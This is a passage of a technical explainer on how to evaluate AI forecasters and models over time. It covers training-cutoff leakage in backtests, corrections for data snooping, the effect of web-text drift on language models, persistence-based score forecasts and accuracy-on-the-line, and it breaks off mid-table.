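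Training and test periods can overlap when outcomes take time to observe. Suppose the company that sorts complaints wants to predict which customers will leave within 90 days of complaining, and its evaluator sets the cutoff at 1 April. The outcome of a complaint made on 15 March is not known until 13 June. If the evaluator fits the method on that case, a forecast supposedly made on 1 April uses information from after that date. The remedy is a gap, or embargo, which *The New Quant* (2025), a survey of language models in finance, also recommends. The evaluator drops every case whose 90 days run past the cutoff, here every complaint made after 1 January. This removes the three most recent months of data, which are the most useful under drift.

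A gap between the training and test periods doesn't help if related series have different cutoffs. The survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026) warns of correlated series that overlap in time. A model trained on one bank's share price through 2020 has learned something about other banks' share prices that year.

The choice of questions can also leak later information. In 2021 a forecaster could have asked whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. An evaluator in 2025 can include that question only because she has died, since otherwise the answer would not be known until 2026. A model that knows it is taking a backtest in 2025 can therefore work out that the answer is no. Paleka and colleagues found this kind of leak in at least 3.8% of the questions in one benchmark and at least 10% in another. Their rule is to include a question only if the evaluator would already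 know the answer whichever way it turned out.

Questions that researchers write afterwards from news reports have a different bias, because news mostly covers things that happened. One such benchmark included a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024, which nobody would have thought to ask beforehand. Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could get more than 80% of that benchmark's yes-or-no questions right by exploiting shortcuts in them.

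### Telling a model to forget

An evaluator can refit a simple statistical method on data up to any date. But a language model trained through 2025 was trained on text about the events of 2020, and telling it to answer as if it were January 2020 doesn't remove that information from its weights.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, tested whether models can follow an instruction to ignore what they learned after a given date. They gave nine models 477 Metaculus questions, of which 201 were resolved before every model's training cutoff and the rest after. They told the models to use only knowledge from before January 2023. If the instruction had worked fully, the models should have done about equally well on both groups, as human forecasters did, with Brier scores of 0.232 and 0.243. The instruction removed 48% of the models' advantage on the older questions. It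 removed 91% on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily reported events is harder to suppress.

Reading the models' reasoning doesn't reveal that later information has leaked in. About 99% of the reasoning from models trained to reason at length didn't mention later events, yet those models kept a larger advantage on the older questions (0.097) than the other models did (0.067).

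*Fake Date Tests* (2026) tests whether models follow an instruction to ignore everything after an early cutoff. It gives a model the same economic statistics and the same instruction twice, changing only the stated date of the forecast. A model that followed the instruction would give the same forecasts both times, but none of the tested models did.

Developers' stated cutoffs are also approximate. One version of GPT-4o, with a stated cutoff of October 2023, responded that it had no knowledge of a meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi that year. When Paleka and colleagues told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. The date may have been a guess, since newspapers in October had discussed a November visit. They suggest leaving a gap of a few months after the stated cutoff, or using the model's release date, which is a safe upper limit as long as nobody updates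 the model or its standing instructions.

### Measuring what leakage adds to a score

A common check for memorisation compares a model's scores on events before and after its cutoff and attributes any advantage on the earlier events to leakage. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (Zhang and Stadie, 2026) shows that this check is unreliable, because the advantage can also come from recency, a model's legitimate knowledge of the period around its cutoff. Similarly, a person who stopped reading the news in December will forecast January better than the following autumn, without having seen either.

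Researchers tested five leading models on questions from ForecastBench, a public forecasting benchmark. They used only questions that resolved at least 30 days after each model's training cutoff, so no answer could have been in the training data. They then split each model's questions at the median date. Four of the five models did significantly better on the earlier half, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the crowd's forecast. The standard check for memorisation would therefore have flagged four models that could not have memorised the answers.

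Adding more questions to a backtest would not show how much leakage inflated its results. Suppose a model's average Brier score on events before its cutoff is 0.15. Without leakage, it might have scored anywhere from 0.15 to 1, the worst possible score, so leakage could have improved the score by anywhere from 0 to 0.85. Zhang and Stadie prove that nothing in the scores can narrow this range, so the evaluator needs some outside reference.

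#### Where leakage does most damage

Zhang and Stadie model leakage as a pull towards the truth. If h is the forecast the model would have made honestly and Y is the outcome (1 or 0), the leaked forecast is

P = (1 − w)h + wY,

where w runs from 0 (no leakage) to 1 (the model simply knows the answer). The remaining error is (1 − w) times the honest error. With b = (h − Y)² as the honest Brier score, leakage improves the score by b·w(2 − w).

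If an event happened and the model would have given it a 40% chance without the leaked information, b is 0.36. With w at one half, the forecast rises to 70% and the score falls to 0.09. The model gets three quarters of the possible improvement in its score from half the leaked information, so a faint memory of the outcome can badly distort a backtest.

Leakage also helps more as b grows, so it helps most on outcomes that would have surprised a forecaster with no later information, provided the training text covered them well. Financial crashes and pandemics tend to be both surprising and well covered, which makes them the worst cases for backtesting a language model.

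#### Two ways to estimate it

Regression discontinuity estimates leakage from the jump in a model's error at its training cutoff. The evaluator plots the error against the date on which each question resolved. Legitimate knowledge should fade gradually with time, so a sudden rise in error at the cutoff is attributed to the loss of memorised outcomes. If the average error approaches 0.14 just before the cutoff and starts at 0.19 just after it, leakage lowers the error near the cutoff by 0.05. To estimate leakage on much older questions, the evaluator must also assume how the error without leakage would have continued back in time. Zhang and Stadie's own data on coding problems did not support that assumption.

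Difference-in-differences compares the audited model with a second model that cannot have memorised any of the outcomes. Suppose the audited model's error rises from 0.15 before its cutoff to 0.23 after it, an increase of 0.08, while the second model's error rises by 0.03 on the same questions. That 0.03 can't come from leakage, so it reflects recency and any change in difficulty. The remaining 0.05 is the estimated effect of leakage, and adding it to the pre-cutoff error of 0.15 gives a leakage-adjusted error of 0.20.

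To validate the methods, Zhang and Stadie planted leakage in a model. They trained two copies of an open model, Qwen3.5-35B, on the same 95 million tokens (words or pieces of words), except that they removed the outcomes of 988 forecasting questions from one copy's training documents. Both copies therefore gained the same background knowledge, but only one learned the answers. The documents were written in the style of news, and the number per question varied at random from 0 to 64.

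The leaked copy had no advantage on questions with no documents. Its advantage in Brier score was about 0.01 with one document, about 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64. With 64 documents, the advantage was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of questions and 0.128 on the hardest. The formula predicted most of these differences within the margin of error, but it overestimated the advantage on the hardest questions. The discontinuity method detected a jump of 0.052 for the leaked copy and no significant jump for the clean one.

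The jump was about twice the true average gain of 0.024. In the planted documents, 83% of the outcomes were "no", so the leaked copy had also learned to lean towards "no". This bias did little harm to its predictions before the cutoff but made them worse afterwards, which widened the jump. A significant jump is good evidence of contamination, but an evaluator who used its size to correct the score could overcorrect.

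Zhang and Stadie then tested real models. None of four leading models showed a significant jump at its own cutoff when compared with models from other developers. When they compared GPT-5.5 with forecasts that earlier GPT-5 models had made in real time, they found a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff, using 60 questions from before that date and 339 from after it. On dated coding problems with known contamination, they found jumps for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at the models' own cutoffs and at none of the other dates they tried.

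These results hold only if the stated cutoff is right to within about a month and performance without leakage changes smoothly through it. If a war broke out that month and made every later question harder, the audited model would show a jump without any leakage, and only a comparison with a second model could reveal the mistake. Both models must also lose accuracy over time at the same rate. When Zhang and Stadie deliberately used the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo as the second model, their main estimate rose to 0.055, although a better-matched model had shown no significant leakage. A finding of no significant leakage doesn't rule it out, because the comparisons could reliably detect only effects larger than about 0.05 to 0.11. The planted leakage came from further training of a single model, so it may not behave exactly like leakage from pretraining.

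### Recent tests are clean but narrow

*Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 18 studies in which a language model makes trading decisions and rated each study's reporting on six threats to validity.

| What the study should report | Studies it applies to | Fully | Partly | Not at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When each piece of information became available | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
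| Whether the model may have memorised the test period | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| How the researchers chose the assets | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Trading costs | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| How they chose the final configuration, and variation between runs | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Separate results for at least two market regimes | 14 | 4 or 6 | 8 or 6 | 2 |

The last row has two sets of numbers because the review's text lists four studies that met the criterion, while its table counts six. Xu and colleagues picked the studies by hand, so the counts can't be read as rates for the whole field. They also rated only what the studies reported, and a study may have handled a problem without mentioning it. Even so, eleven of sixteen studies disclosed nothing about whether their model had been trained on data from the test period.

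Of ten studies that used real market prices, eight had no continuous test as long as a year, partly because researchers were trying to avoid leakage. Testing only after the training cutoff avoids it, but the available period may be a few calm months. Researchers could include a crisis by testing on 2008 or March 2020, but the model's training data would describe what happened. They could instead test each crisis on a model trained before it, but then both the model and the market conditions would differ between tests, and either could explain a poor result. Zhang and Stadie's methods offer little help with 2008, because a jump at a 2025 cutoff is not direct evidence about events 17 years earlier, and no capable language model has training data that ends before 2008.

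Comparing models makes the clean period shorter still, because the questions must come after the latest cutoff of any model in the comparison.

One way to keep later information out of a backtest is to use models trained only on text up to a fixed date. Arunkumar and colleagues used ChronoGPT, a family with a separate model for the end of each year from 1999 to 2024. To read a document from the US central bank, they used the model whose training text ended the year before. They also asked these models and ordinary ones whether US growth in a past quarter had been above or below 2%, giving only the date. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen strong quarter above a randomly chosen weak one, which is 0.5 for guessing.

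Models that could not have known most of the answers still scored up to 0.64, because they had learned to associate dates with good or bad times. An evaluator who treated any score above 0.5 as evidence of memory would have wrongly concluded that these models had leakage. Six of seven ordinary models scored significantly higher than these models on the same questions, so those six probably remembered which years had been good.

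The memory had no detectable effect on actual forecasts of growth. However, the differences in forecast error were a few per cent, and a backtest over 50 quarters could reliably detect only differences of 8.8% or more. Models trained only on text from before the test period are also small. ChronoGPT has about 1.55 billion parameters, so its result in an old crisis is weak evidence of how a frontier model would have done with the same information.

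If a forecast is frozen before the event happens, neither memory of the outcome nor later data can influence it. OpenAI has used a frozen forecast to predict a new model's misbehaviour before release. But the evaluator has to wait, and can test only the events that happen to occur, so ten years of forecasts might include one severe crisis or none. A developer could also freeze fifty forecasts and publish only the best.

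### Selection as leakage through the designer

Choosing the best of many configurations by their test results lets later information into a backtest, even if each configuration used only data from before the cutoff, because the choice depends on results from after it. Xu and colleagues found this problem in FinMem, a trading agent whose developers chose the risk setting that earned the most during the test period.

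Sridhar, Jain and colleagues (2026) openly acknowledge the same problem in *Event Signature Transfer*. Their method takes the shape of a past event, such as the spring snowmelt on a river in 2009, and adds it to the forecast for a similar later event. It reduced forecast error by 22–90% across twelve real episodes. They knew the outcomes when they chose the episodes and settings, and they report the gains as in-sample evidence of what the method can express, not of how well anyone could have used it in advance.

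Suppose a developer backtests many independent trading strategies, none of which has any skill, and their results differ only by luck and follow a normal distribution. The best of 10 is expected to score about 1.5 standard deviations above average, and the best of 100 about 2.5. If one standard deviation is 10 percentage points of annual return, the best of 100 useless strategies will appear to beat the average by about 25 points. A single useless strategy has about a 2% chance of scoring at least two standard deviations above average, but the chance that at least one of 100 does so is about 90%.

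The number of attempts depends on what the developer compares. Xu and colleagues give the example of four prompts and three memory settings, with each combination run five times. A developer who compares the averages is choosing among 12 configurations, but one who picks the best single run is choosing among 60 results. Those 60 results are not independent, because repeated runs share the same market history.

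A backtest can also reward overconfidence when the outcomes of its questions are correlated. Paleka and colleagues imagine a benchmark of political questions about 2025, with forecasts made in September 2024. A forecaster who treats one presidential candidate's victory as certain has roughly an even chance of getting many related questions right and beating a more careful forecaster. With enough entrants, the highest scorer is probably someone who gambled in this way. Testing over several periods reduces the problem, provided that each period has its own forecast date, so that the same election doesn't determine the results in all of them.

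#### White's reality check

*A Reality Check for Data Snooping* (White, 2000) offers a test for whether the best of many strategies is better than a benchmark or merely lucky.

1. For every strategy tried, compute its advantage over the benchmark in each period, and its average advantage.
2. Record the largest average advantage. This is the result that needs explaining.
3. Build an artificial history by drawing blocks of consecutive periods at random from the real one, with repeats allowed. Use the same blocks for every strategy, so that similar strategies stay similar.
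4. In the artificial history, recompute each strategy's average advantage and subtract its real average from step 1. What remains is the effect of chance alone. Record the largest value.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, say 1,000 times, and count how often the largest chance value is at least as big as the one in step 2.

If that happens in 300 of 1,000 artificial histories, the winner is unremarkable, but if it happens in only 10, luck is a poor explanation. The test compares the winner with the best chance result among all the strategies, so a developer who tried 100 strategies needs a better result than one who tried 10. *Data-Snooping, Technical Trading Rule Performance, and the Bootstrap* (Sullivan, Timmermann and White, 1998) applied the test to simple rules for trading on past prices. One known weakness is that adding poor strategies to the pool can make the test too cautious, so that it misses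 a good one (nm.dev, *on whites 2000 reality check*, 2011). Hansen proposed a correction in 2005.

#### The probability of backtest overfitting

In *The Probability of Backtest Overfitting* (2017), Bailey, Borwein and colleagues examine how often the best performer in a backtest turns out to be a poor choice. They argue that holding out one period for a final test is unreliable in investment research, so they use many splits of the same history instead.

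1. Put the returns of all the configurations in a table, with a row for each period and a column for each configuration.
2. Cut the rows into an even number of equal blocks, such as 16.
3. Choose half the blocks as the selection set and keep the other half for testing. With 16 blocks there are 12,870 ways to do this.
4. For each split, find the configuration that did best in the selection set and see where it ranks in the test set.
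5. The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of splits in which that winner ranks below the median in the test set.

If no configuration has any skill, the winner's later rank is random, and the probability that it falls below the median averages about one half. A value near zero means that the selected configurations almost always beat the median on other parts of the same history. They may still lose money if the median configuration does.

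Both methods need a complete record of what the developer tried, including abandoned attempts. Xu and colleagues found no study in their review that applied this calculation or any other correction for the number of attempts. Published averages don't contain enough information for others to make such a correction later.

Both also reuse one history, so they cannot show how a strategy would do in a market regime absent from it. They don't detect memorisation either. A trading agent that has memorised past prices will do well in every block of the table, and its probability of overfitting will be close to zero.

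## Forecasting performance as data change gradually

If a model's input data change slowly, its score on last year's data should predict next year's score better than its average score over the past decade. Thomas and colleagues tested this on language models after measuring how much web text changes and whether the change affects a model trained on it.

### How web text changes

The researchers compared each year's text in three collections of web text that developers use for pretraining with that of 2013, the earliest year in all three. The median document grew longer over time, and the text became easier to compress. The mix of topics and parts of speech moved further from its 2013 values almost every year. The researchers also used an embedding model, which represents each document as a point and places documents with similar meanings close together. The centre of each year's points drifted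 steadily. By the end, the centre within a single collection had moved about as far as the distance between the centres of two of the collections in 2013.

Changes in filtering don't seem to explain these trends. The documents' quality scores stayed nearly constant in two of the collections, and in the third they changed much only in the last two years.

Some of the change was abrupt, including the jump in 2017, when Common Crawl widened its coverage. A detector's estimate of the share of text written by AI was flat until ChatGPT's release in November 2022, then rose sharply. Most of the other trends started years earlier, so AI-written text can't be their main cause, though it may have sped them up.

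### Training on one year at a time

Thomas and colleagues studied whether these changes affect a model's performance. They trained a separate small language model, with 411 million parameters, on each year of each collection, then tested every model on every year. Each model trained on the same amount of text, about 8.2 billion tokens. They measured loss, which is lower when a model assigns a higher probability to the text that comes next.

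Let L(s, t) be the loss on text from year t of a model trained on text from year s. Some years are harder to predict than others whatever the training data, so the researchers subtracted the loss of a model trained on the test year itself:

ΔL(s, t) = L(s, t) − L(t, t).

If a model trained on 2015 text had a loss of 3.10 on 2020 text, and a model trained on 2020 text had a loss of 3.00, the excess loss would be 0.10.

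In all three collections, excess loss was smallest between neighbouring years and grew smoothly with the gap. It was also larger when the training year came before the test year than when it came after. One likely reason is that people writing in 2020 still mentioned the events of 2015, but nobody in 2015 wrote about the pandemic. An evaluator forecasting a model's future performance always works in the harder direction, from earlier training data to later test data.

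Real models train on many years of data at once, which should weaken the effect. *Drift Happens* (2026) describes a similar grid of training cutoffs and test periods in which each model trains on everything up to its cutoff. Thomas and colleagues compared models trained on all web text up to a given year with models trained on only the last five years of it. The models trained on recent text usually had a lower loss on the next year's web text and medical papers, but there was no clear difference on papers from arXiv, a preprint site.

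### Four ways to forecast the next score

The backtest used 13 open models from four families. Six have an optional thinking mode, and the researchers counted those again with the mode switched on, for a total of 19. They tested the models on 12 datasets of dated tasks, such as classifying patents, rating the severity of software flaws and answering questions about the news. Each model had a score for every year of material and, on ten of the datasets, for every month. The forecaster received a model's scores up to one period and predicted its score for the next.

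Each model stays the same while the test material gets newer. The models came out in 2024 and 2025, and most of the material is older than that, so nobody could have recorded these scores in 2012. Some of the answers are also newer than the material. The patents, for example, have their current official classifications, which may differ from the ones they had when they were granted. So the backtest withholds later scores from the forecaster, but it doesn't recreate what an evaluator would have known at the time.

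An evaluator who reports one score for a whole benchmark is in effect forecasting with the historical mean, the plain average of all past scores. Persistence uses only the latest score. Simple exponential smoothing is a compromise between the two. It keeps a running level ℓ and moves it part of the way towards each new score y:

new ℓ = αy + (1 − α) × old ℓ.

The forecast is the latest level. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly old scores lose their influence. At α = 1, the method is the same as persistence.

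Suppose the model that sorts customer complaints had accuracies of 90, 88, 87, 84 and 82% over five years. For year six, the historical mean forecasts 86.2% and persistence forecasts 82%. With α at 0.5 and a starting level of 90, the smoothed level falls to 89, 88, 86 and then 84, so smoothing forecasts 84%. If accuracy in year six is 81%, persistence misses by one point, smoothing by three and the historical mean by 5.2.

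*Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026) describes the fourth method, a neural network with 120 million parameters pretrained on a large collection of real and artificial time series. The network forecasts a new series from its history without further fitting, much as a language model continues a text. Each forecast is a set of quantiles, such as the value that the next score has a 90% chance of staying below.

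### How accurate the forecasts were

The table gives the average error in percentage points. The last column is for LiveCodeBench, a set of 1,055 coding problems released between May 2023 and April 2025. Thomas and colleagues used published results for 28 models on this set.

| Method | 12 datasets, yearly | 12 datasets, monthly (10 used) | LiveCodeBench, monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical mean | 3.08 | 2.16 | 15.49 |
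| Straight-line trend | 2.76 | 1.53 | 8.54 |
| Exponential smoothing | 2.09 | 1.37 | 9.07 |
| Persistence | 2.00 | 1.74 | 8.51 |
| Chronos-2 | 1.94 | 1.34 | 8.84 |

Persistence had about a third less error than the historical mean for yearly forecasts and a fifth less for monthly ones. Because scores on these datasets didn't change much, these reductions amount to about one percentage point and less than half a point, respectively. The reduction on LiveCodeBench was far larger, at 45.1%, or seven points.

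Memorisation could account for some of that gain, since a model trained on the older problems will have inflated early scores, which raise the historical mean. When the researchers used only months after each model's training cutoff for both the history and the forecast, persistence still had a 39.0% lower error than the historical mean.

The paper's table only partly supports the abstract's claim that time-series methods predict future performance best. Chronos-2 outperformed persistence by 0.06 points on yearly forecasts but did worse than persistence on LiveCodeBench. The monthly scores were the only ones on which every more complex method outperformed persistence.

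A forecast based on an older score is also more likely to be badly wrong. As the score's age rose from one month to 48, the 90th-percentile error grew by 2.5 points, more than the errors at lower percentiles did.

### Choosing a model by its forecast

A company choosing between models cares about regret, the gap in accuracy between the model it picked and the one that turned out best. With yearly scores, persistence and Chronos-2 both led to the best choice more often than the historical mean did, and roughly halved the share of choices with a regret above two points.

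The worst failure in the study was on classifying arXiv papers by subject. The historical mean picked Llama-3.1-70B in all 11 test years, although Qwen3-32B in thinking mode was the best model in ten of them. Llama had done better on the oldest papers, which kept its average higher long after Qwen had overtaken it.

With monthly scores, selecting models by persistence forecasts gave worse results than selecting them by the historical mean on both measures. Much of persistence's gain in accuracy came from reducing the error that all models share, which doesn't affect their ranking. Chronos-2's gain depended less on this shared error. Its forecast error was 38.2% below the historical mean's overall and 23.3% below with the shared part removed, and it improved monthly selection.

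Persistence probably did worse than the plain average because it ranks models on a single month's scores. If two models are one point apart and chance can move a month's score by two points, last month's order will often be wrong. An average over a year or more is much steadier.

How quickly an evaluation goes out of date also depends on the subject. Thomas and colleagues tested whether past results could predict which of their two training mixtures, all years or the last five, would do better in the coming year. The most recent evaluation was right in 97% of cases. A five-year-old evaluation on web text was right in 51%, which is close to chance. On medical and arXiv papers, however, the older evaluations were almost as reliable as recent ones.

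### Why persistence works under drift and fails at a break

Suppose a model's accuracy falls by d points every year. Persistence will be d points too high each time, because it repeats the previous year's accuracy. Exponential smoothing settles at d/α points too high, which is 2d when α is 0.5. The historical mean of n years is d(n + 1)/2 points too high, which is 5.5d after ten years and increases with each year added.

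The latest score has a disadvantage too, because it includes all the chance variation in one period's sample, which an average would reduce. This would explain why smoothing beat persistence on monthly scores but not on yearly ones. A month has fewer test cases than a year, and therefore more noise, and it also has less drift.

Persistence is also less accurate than methods that can model a steady increase. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (2026) predicts how AI agents' scores rise as they spend more computation on a task. Carrying the last early score forward gave a root-mean-square error of 3.10, compared with 2.52 for a curve fitted separately to each model's progress.

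All these methods rely on the next period resembling recent ones or continuing their trend. Suppose in year seven the company starts selling in a new country and the complaint model's accuracy drops to 60%.

| Year | Actual accuracy | Historical mean | Persistence | Smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 81 | 86.2 | 82 | 84 |
| 7 | 60 | 85.3 | 81 | 82.5 |
| 8 | 59 | 81.7 | 60 | 71.3 |
| 9 | 58 | 78.9 | 59 | 65.1 |

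Persistence gives no warning of a break. Up to year six, its forecasts had missed by 2, 1, 3, 2 and 1 points, so an evaluator might reasonably have expected a miss of about two points in year seven, but it was 21. A straight line through the first six years would have done little better, forecasting about 79%. Persistence is accurate again within a year of the drop, while in year nine smoothing is still seven points too high and the historical mean is 21 points too high.

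A more powerful forecaster would not have predicted the drop either. A second company could have the same six scores and never enter a new country. Any method that uses only the scores must give both companies the same forecast, so it can't be right for both. Chronos-2 can also take known future events as input, such as the date of a launch. But it would still need some evidence of how a launch affects accuracy, and this company has no earlier launches to provide it.

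Errors can grow smoothly as scores get older even if the data changed abruptly. Suppose accuracy is 80% every month for years, then drops to 60% and stays there. A forecast based on a score k months old is wrong by 20 points for the k months after the drop and exactly right otherwise, so its average error rises in proportion to k, just as it would under steady drift. The grid of training and test years is better evidence of whether the change was gradual, because an abrupt change would divide it into blocks, with low excess loss where the training and test years are on the same side of the break and high excess loss where they are on opposite sides.

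Thomas and colleagues identify abrupt changes only in the web text, in 2017 and after November 2022. They don't link any of their largest forecast errors to an abrupt change at a known date, and they average errors over all test periods, so their results don't show how any method performed when the data changed abruptly.

The material that models work with can change greatly within a year. *Still Fresh?* (2026) examines a benchmark that tests whether search systems can find the right software documentation. Between October 2024 and October 2025, the number of documents in one of its main sources, the LangChain code repository, fell from 11,037 to 3,628. LangChain's share of the documents that support the benchmark's answers fell from 51% to 25%.

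### Forecasting models that don't exist yet

Success at forecasting one model's score on new material is little evidence that an evaluator can forecast how next year's models will do on today's benchmarks, because in the second case the test stays fixed while developers change how they build models.

Forecasting a new model's scores is much easier once the evaluator has some of them. For 27 recent models, *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* predicted the remaining scores to within 4.83 points from five known scores, and to within 2.57 points from ten. Before a model exists, forecasters have to extrapolate from something else, usually the date or the amount of training compute.

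Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, tested the second approach on thousands of open models. For each amount of pretraining computation, they estimated the score that 98% of models would stay below. They fitted this boundary to models from one period and checked it against models from the next three months. On four of six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the boundary stayed within two percentage points of 98%. On hard mathematics problems, too many newer models exceeded it because training methods kept improving. The researchers estimate that the mathematics boundary for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% to 94% over the full study period. They also evaluated 2,400 models not on the original leaderboard, some released as late as March 2026. The old boundaries mostly held for these models too,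 and mathematics was again the main exception.

Outcomes are now available for the forecasts that Pimpale and colleagues finalized in February 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the best scores at the end of 2025 and the median forecasts of 421 people who answered a survey about a year earlier. Cybench consists of security competition tasks, and RE-Bench consists of machine-learning research problems on which a score of 1 matches human experts.

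| Benchmark | Best score before the forecasts | Pimpale and colleagues, for January 2026 | Survey median | Result, end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 71.7% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.61 | 0.73 | 1.1 | 1.13 |

Pimpale and colleagues' closest forecast, for SWE-bench Verified, was six points too high. But persistence would have missed by only nine points, so their skill score is about 0.34. Their Cybench forecast was 16 points too low, but persistence would have been 47 points too low, so their skill score is 0.66. The RE-Bench comparison is rougher because their forecast assumed little effort to get the best out of the agents, and the result covers only five of the seven tasks.

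The Cybench error was well above the typical error of 9.5 points in the forecasters' backtest, which used other benchmarks and test windows as short as two months. The forecasts were too low on Cybench and RE-Bench, as the forecasters had warned they might be, but not on SWE-bench Verified.

Forecasts based mainly on judgement have both underestimated and overestimated AI progress. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that superforecasters, people with strong records on past questions, gave an average probability of 9.7% to the AI progress that occurred on four benchmarks, while experts in the field gave 24.6%. AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027* predicted progress that was too fast. The group's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* puts actual progress at about 65% of the predicted pace.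 The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the middle of 2025, which no model had reached by the end of the year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, looked for breaks in the trend of AI progress. They put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a common scale by assuming that a model's score is σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. They then fitted a straight line to the capability of the leading models up to September 2024, a cutoff they chose to fall just before the first reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. The line slightly underestimated capability over the following year, probably because of these models.

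The change in trend estimated from the data came in April 2024, several months before reasoning models appeared. The rate of improvement nearly doubled then, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. In simulations with moderate noise, the method took two to three months to detect a doubling in the rate. It also raised a false alarm in 38% of simulated histories in which the rate never changed.

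## Predicting accuracy after a shift from accuracy before it

An evaluator cannot predict an abrupt change from one model's past scores. But after the change, the evaluator can measure how much accuracy some models lost and use those results to predict the loss for others.

### Accuracy on the line

For image classifiers, accuracy after a shift is often close to a linear function of accuracy before it. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) studied more than 3,000 models, from logistic regression to modern neural networks. They trained many models on one dataset, then tested each on held-out images from the same source and on images from a different source. When they plotted the two accuracies against each other, the points lay close to a straight line for most pairs of datasets.

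The line gives a far more precise prediction than earlier theory, which showed only that the two accuracies could differ by at most a measure of the distance between the two distributions. Under that bound, if the distance is 0.2, a model with 80% accuracy before the shift could have anywhere from 60% to 100% after it.

It is straight only after a change of scale called the probit transform. The probit of an accuracy p, written Φ⁻¹(p), is the number of standard deviations below which a normally distributed quantity falls with probability p. An accuracy of 50% has a probit of 0, 84.1% has a probit of 1 and 97.7% has a probit of 2. The relationship is

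Φ⁻¹(acc_out) = a·Φ⁻¹(acc_in) + b,

where acc_in is accuracy before the shift, acc_out is accuracy after it, and a and b are the line's slope and intercept.

Suppose a is 1 and b is −0.5. A model with 84.1% accuracy before the shift has a probit of 1, which falls to 0.5, so its accuracy after the shift is 69.1%. A model with 97.7% accuracy has a probit of 2, which falls to 1.5, so its accuracy drops to 93.3%. The weaker model loses 15 points and the stronger one loses 4.4. An evaluator who subtracted the weaker model's 15-point loss from the stronger model's score would have forecast 82.7%, more than ten points too low.

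Miller and colleagues measured the fit with R², the share of variation in rescaled post-shift accuracy that the line accounts for. CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are standard collections of labelled photographs.

| Training data | Test after the shift | R² |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10.2, new photographs collected in a similar way | 0.997 |
| ImageNet | ImageNet-V2, likewise | 0.996 |
| CIFAR-10 | CINIC-10, photographs from another source | 0.991 |
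| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with artificial fog | 0.990 |
| Satellite images, 2002–2013 | Images from 2016–2018, scored on the worst region | 0.984 |
| Wildlife photographs | Cameras in new places | 0.881 with pretraining, 0.536 without |
| CIFAR-10 | The same photographs with random (Gaussian) noise | 0.44 |
| Camelyon17, tissue samples from several hospitals | A new hospital | No clear line |

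The wide range of models, from very weak to very strong, helps raise these figures. Changing a model's settings, training it for longer or giving it more of the same data moved it along the line but not away from it.

Accuracy before the shift was a very poor predictor of accuracy after it on Camelyon17, where models classify patches of tissue by whether they contain a tumour. The hospitals stain and photograph their samples differently. Models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals ranged from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% at the new one. Averaging each model's accuracy over ten training runs didn't remove the spread, so models with equal accuracy before the shift could still differ greatly after it.

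#### Why a line might appear

Miller and colleagues analysed a simplified case to explain the line. Two classes of data form round clouds of points in d-dimensional space, and a linear classifier separates them. A shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by α and their width by γ, and also displaces them in a random direction. The rescaled accuracies then fall near a line with slope α/γ. If the clouds move 30% closer together and keep their width, the slope is 0.7.

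The random displacement has little effect because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the one direction the classifier uses. Deviations from the line shrink in proportion to 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions. The argument holds only if the shift is unrelated to what the model has learned and the clouds keep their shape.

The researchers tested the shape requirement on real images. Photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, so adding the same amount of noise in every direction changes the shape of the data. When the researchers instead added noise that varied in the same way as the photographs, R² rose from 0.44 to 0.93. This supports the explanation for that one failure, though the theory covers only simple data and linear models.

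#### What the line can forecast

Each shift has its own line, so this method can't be used for a shift until models have been tested on it. A later study fitted lines to the same collection of models. For a model with 95% accuracy on CIFAR-10, these lines predict about 88% on CIFAR-10.1, 84% on CIFAR-10.2, 87% in artificial fog and 83% in artificial snow. Although CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2 are both attempts to recreate the original test, using the line for one to predict accuracy on the other would give an error of about four points.

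The R² figures also describe how well each line fits the models used to draw it. A backtest would fit the line to older models and use it to predict the accuracy of newer ones, which would show whether a new kind of model departs from it. On the wildlife photographs, models pretrained on ImageNet followed a different line from models trained from scratch, so an evaluator who had only the line for the latter would have misjudged the pretrained models. Miller and colleagues suggest that ImageNet's more varied camera angles helped the pretrained models with cameras in new places. On the satellite images, which were all taken from above, both kinds of model followed the same line.

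### Estimating the line without correct answers

Marking answers is often the slowest part of an evaluation. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) found a way to estimate the line relating accuracy before a shift to accuracy after it without marking any post-shift cases. Their method uses the agreement between two models, which is the share of cases on which they give the same answer, right or wrong. In their experiments, when neural networks' accuracies fell on a line, the agreements between pairs of networks did too, usually with about the same slope and intercept.

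Suppose the company has three neural networks for sorting customer complaints. It runs all three on complaints from its old market and on the first complaints from the new country.

| Pair | Agreement in the old market | Agreement in the new country |
|---|---|---|
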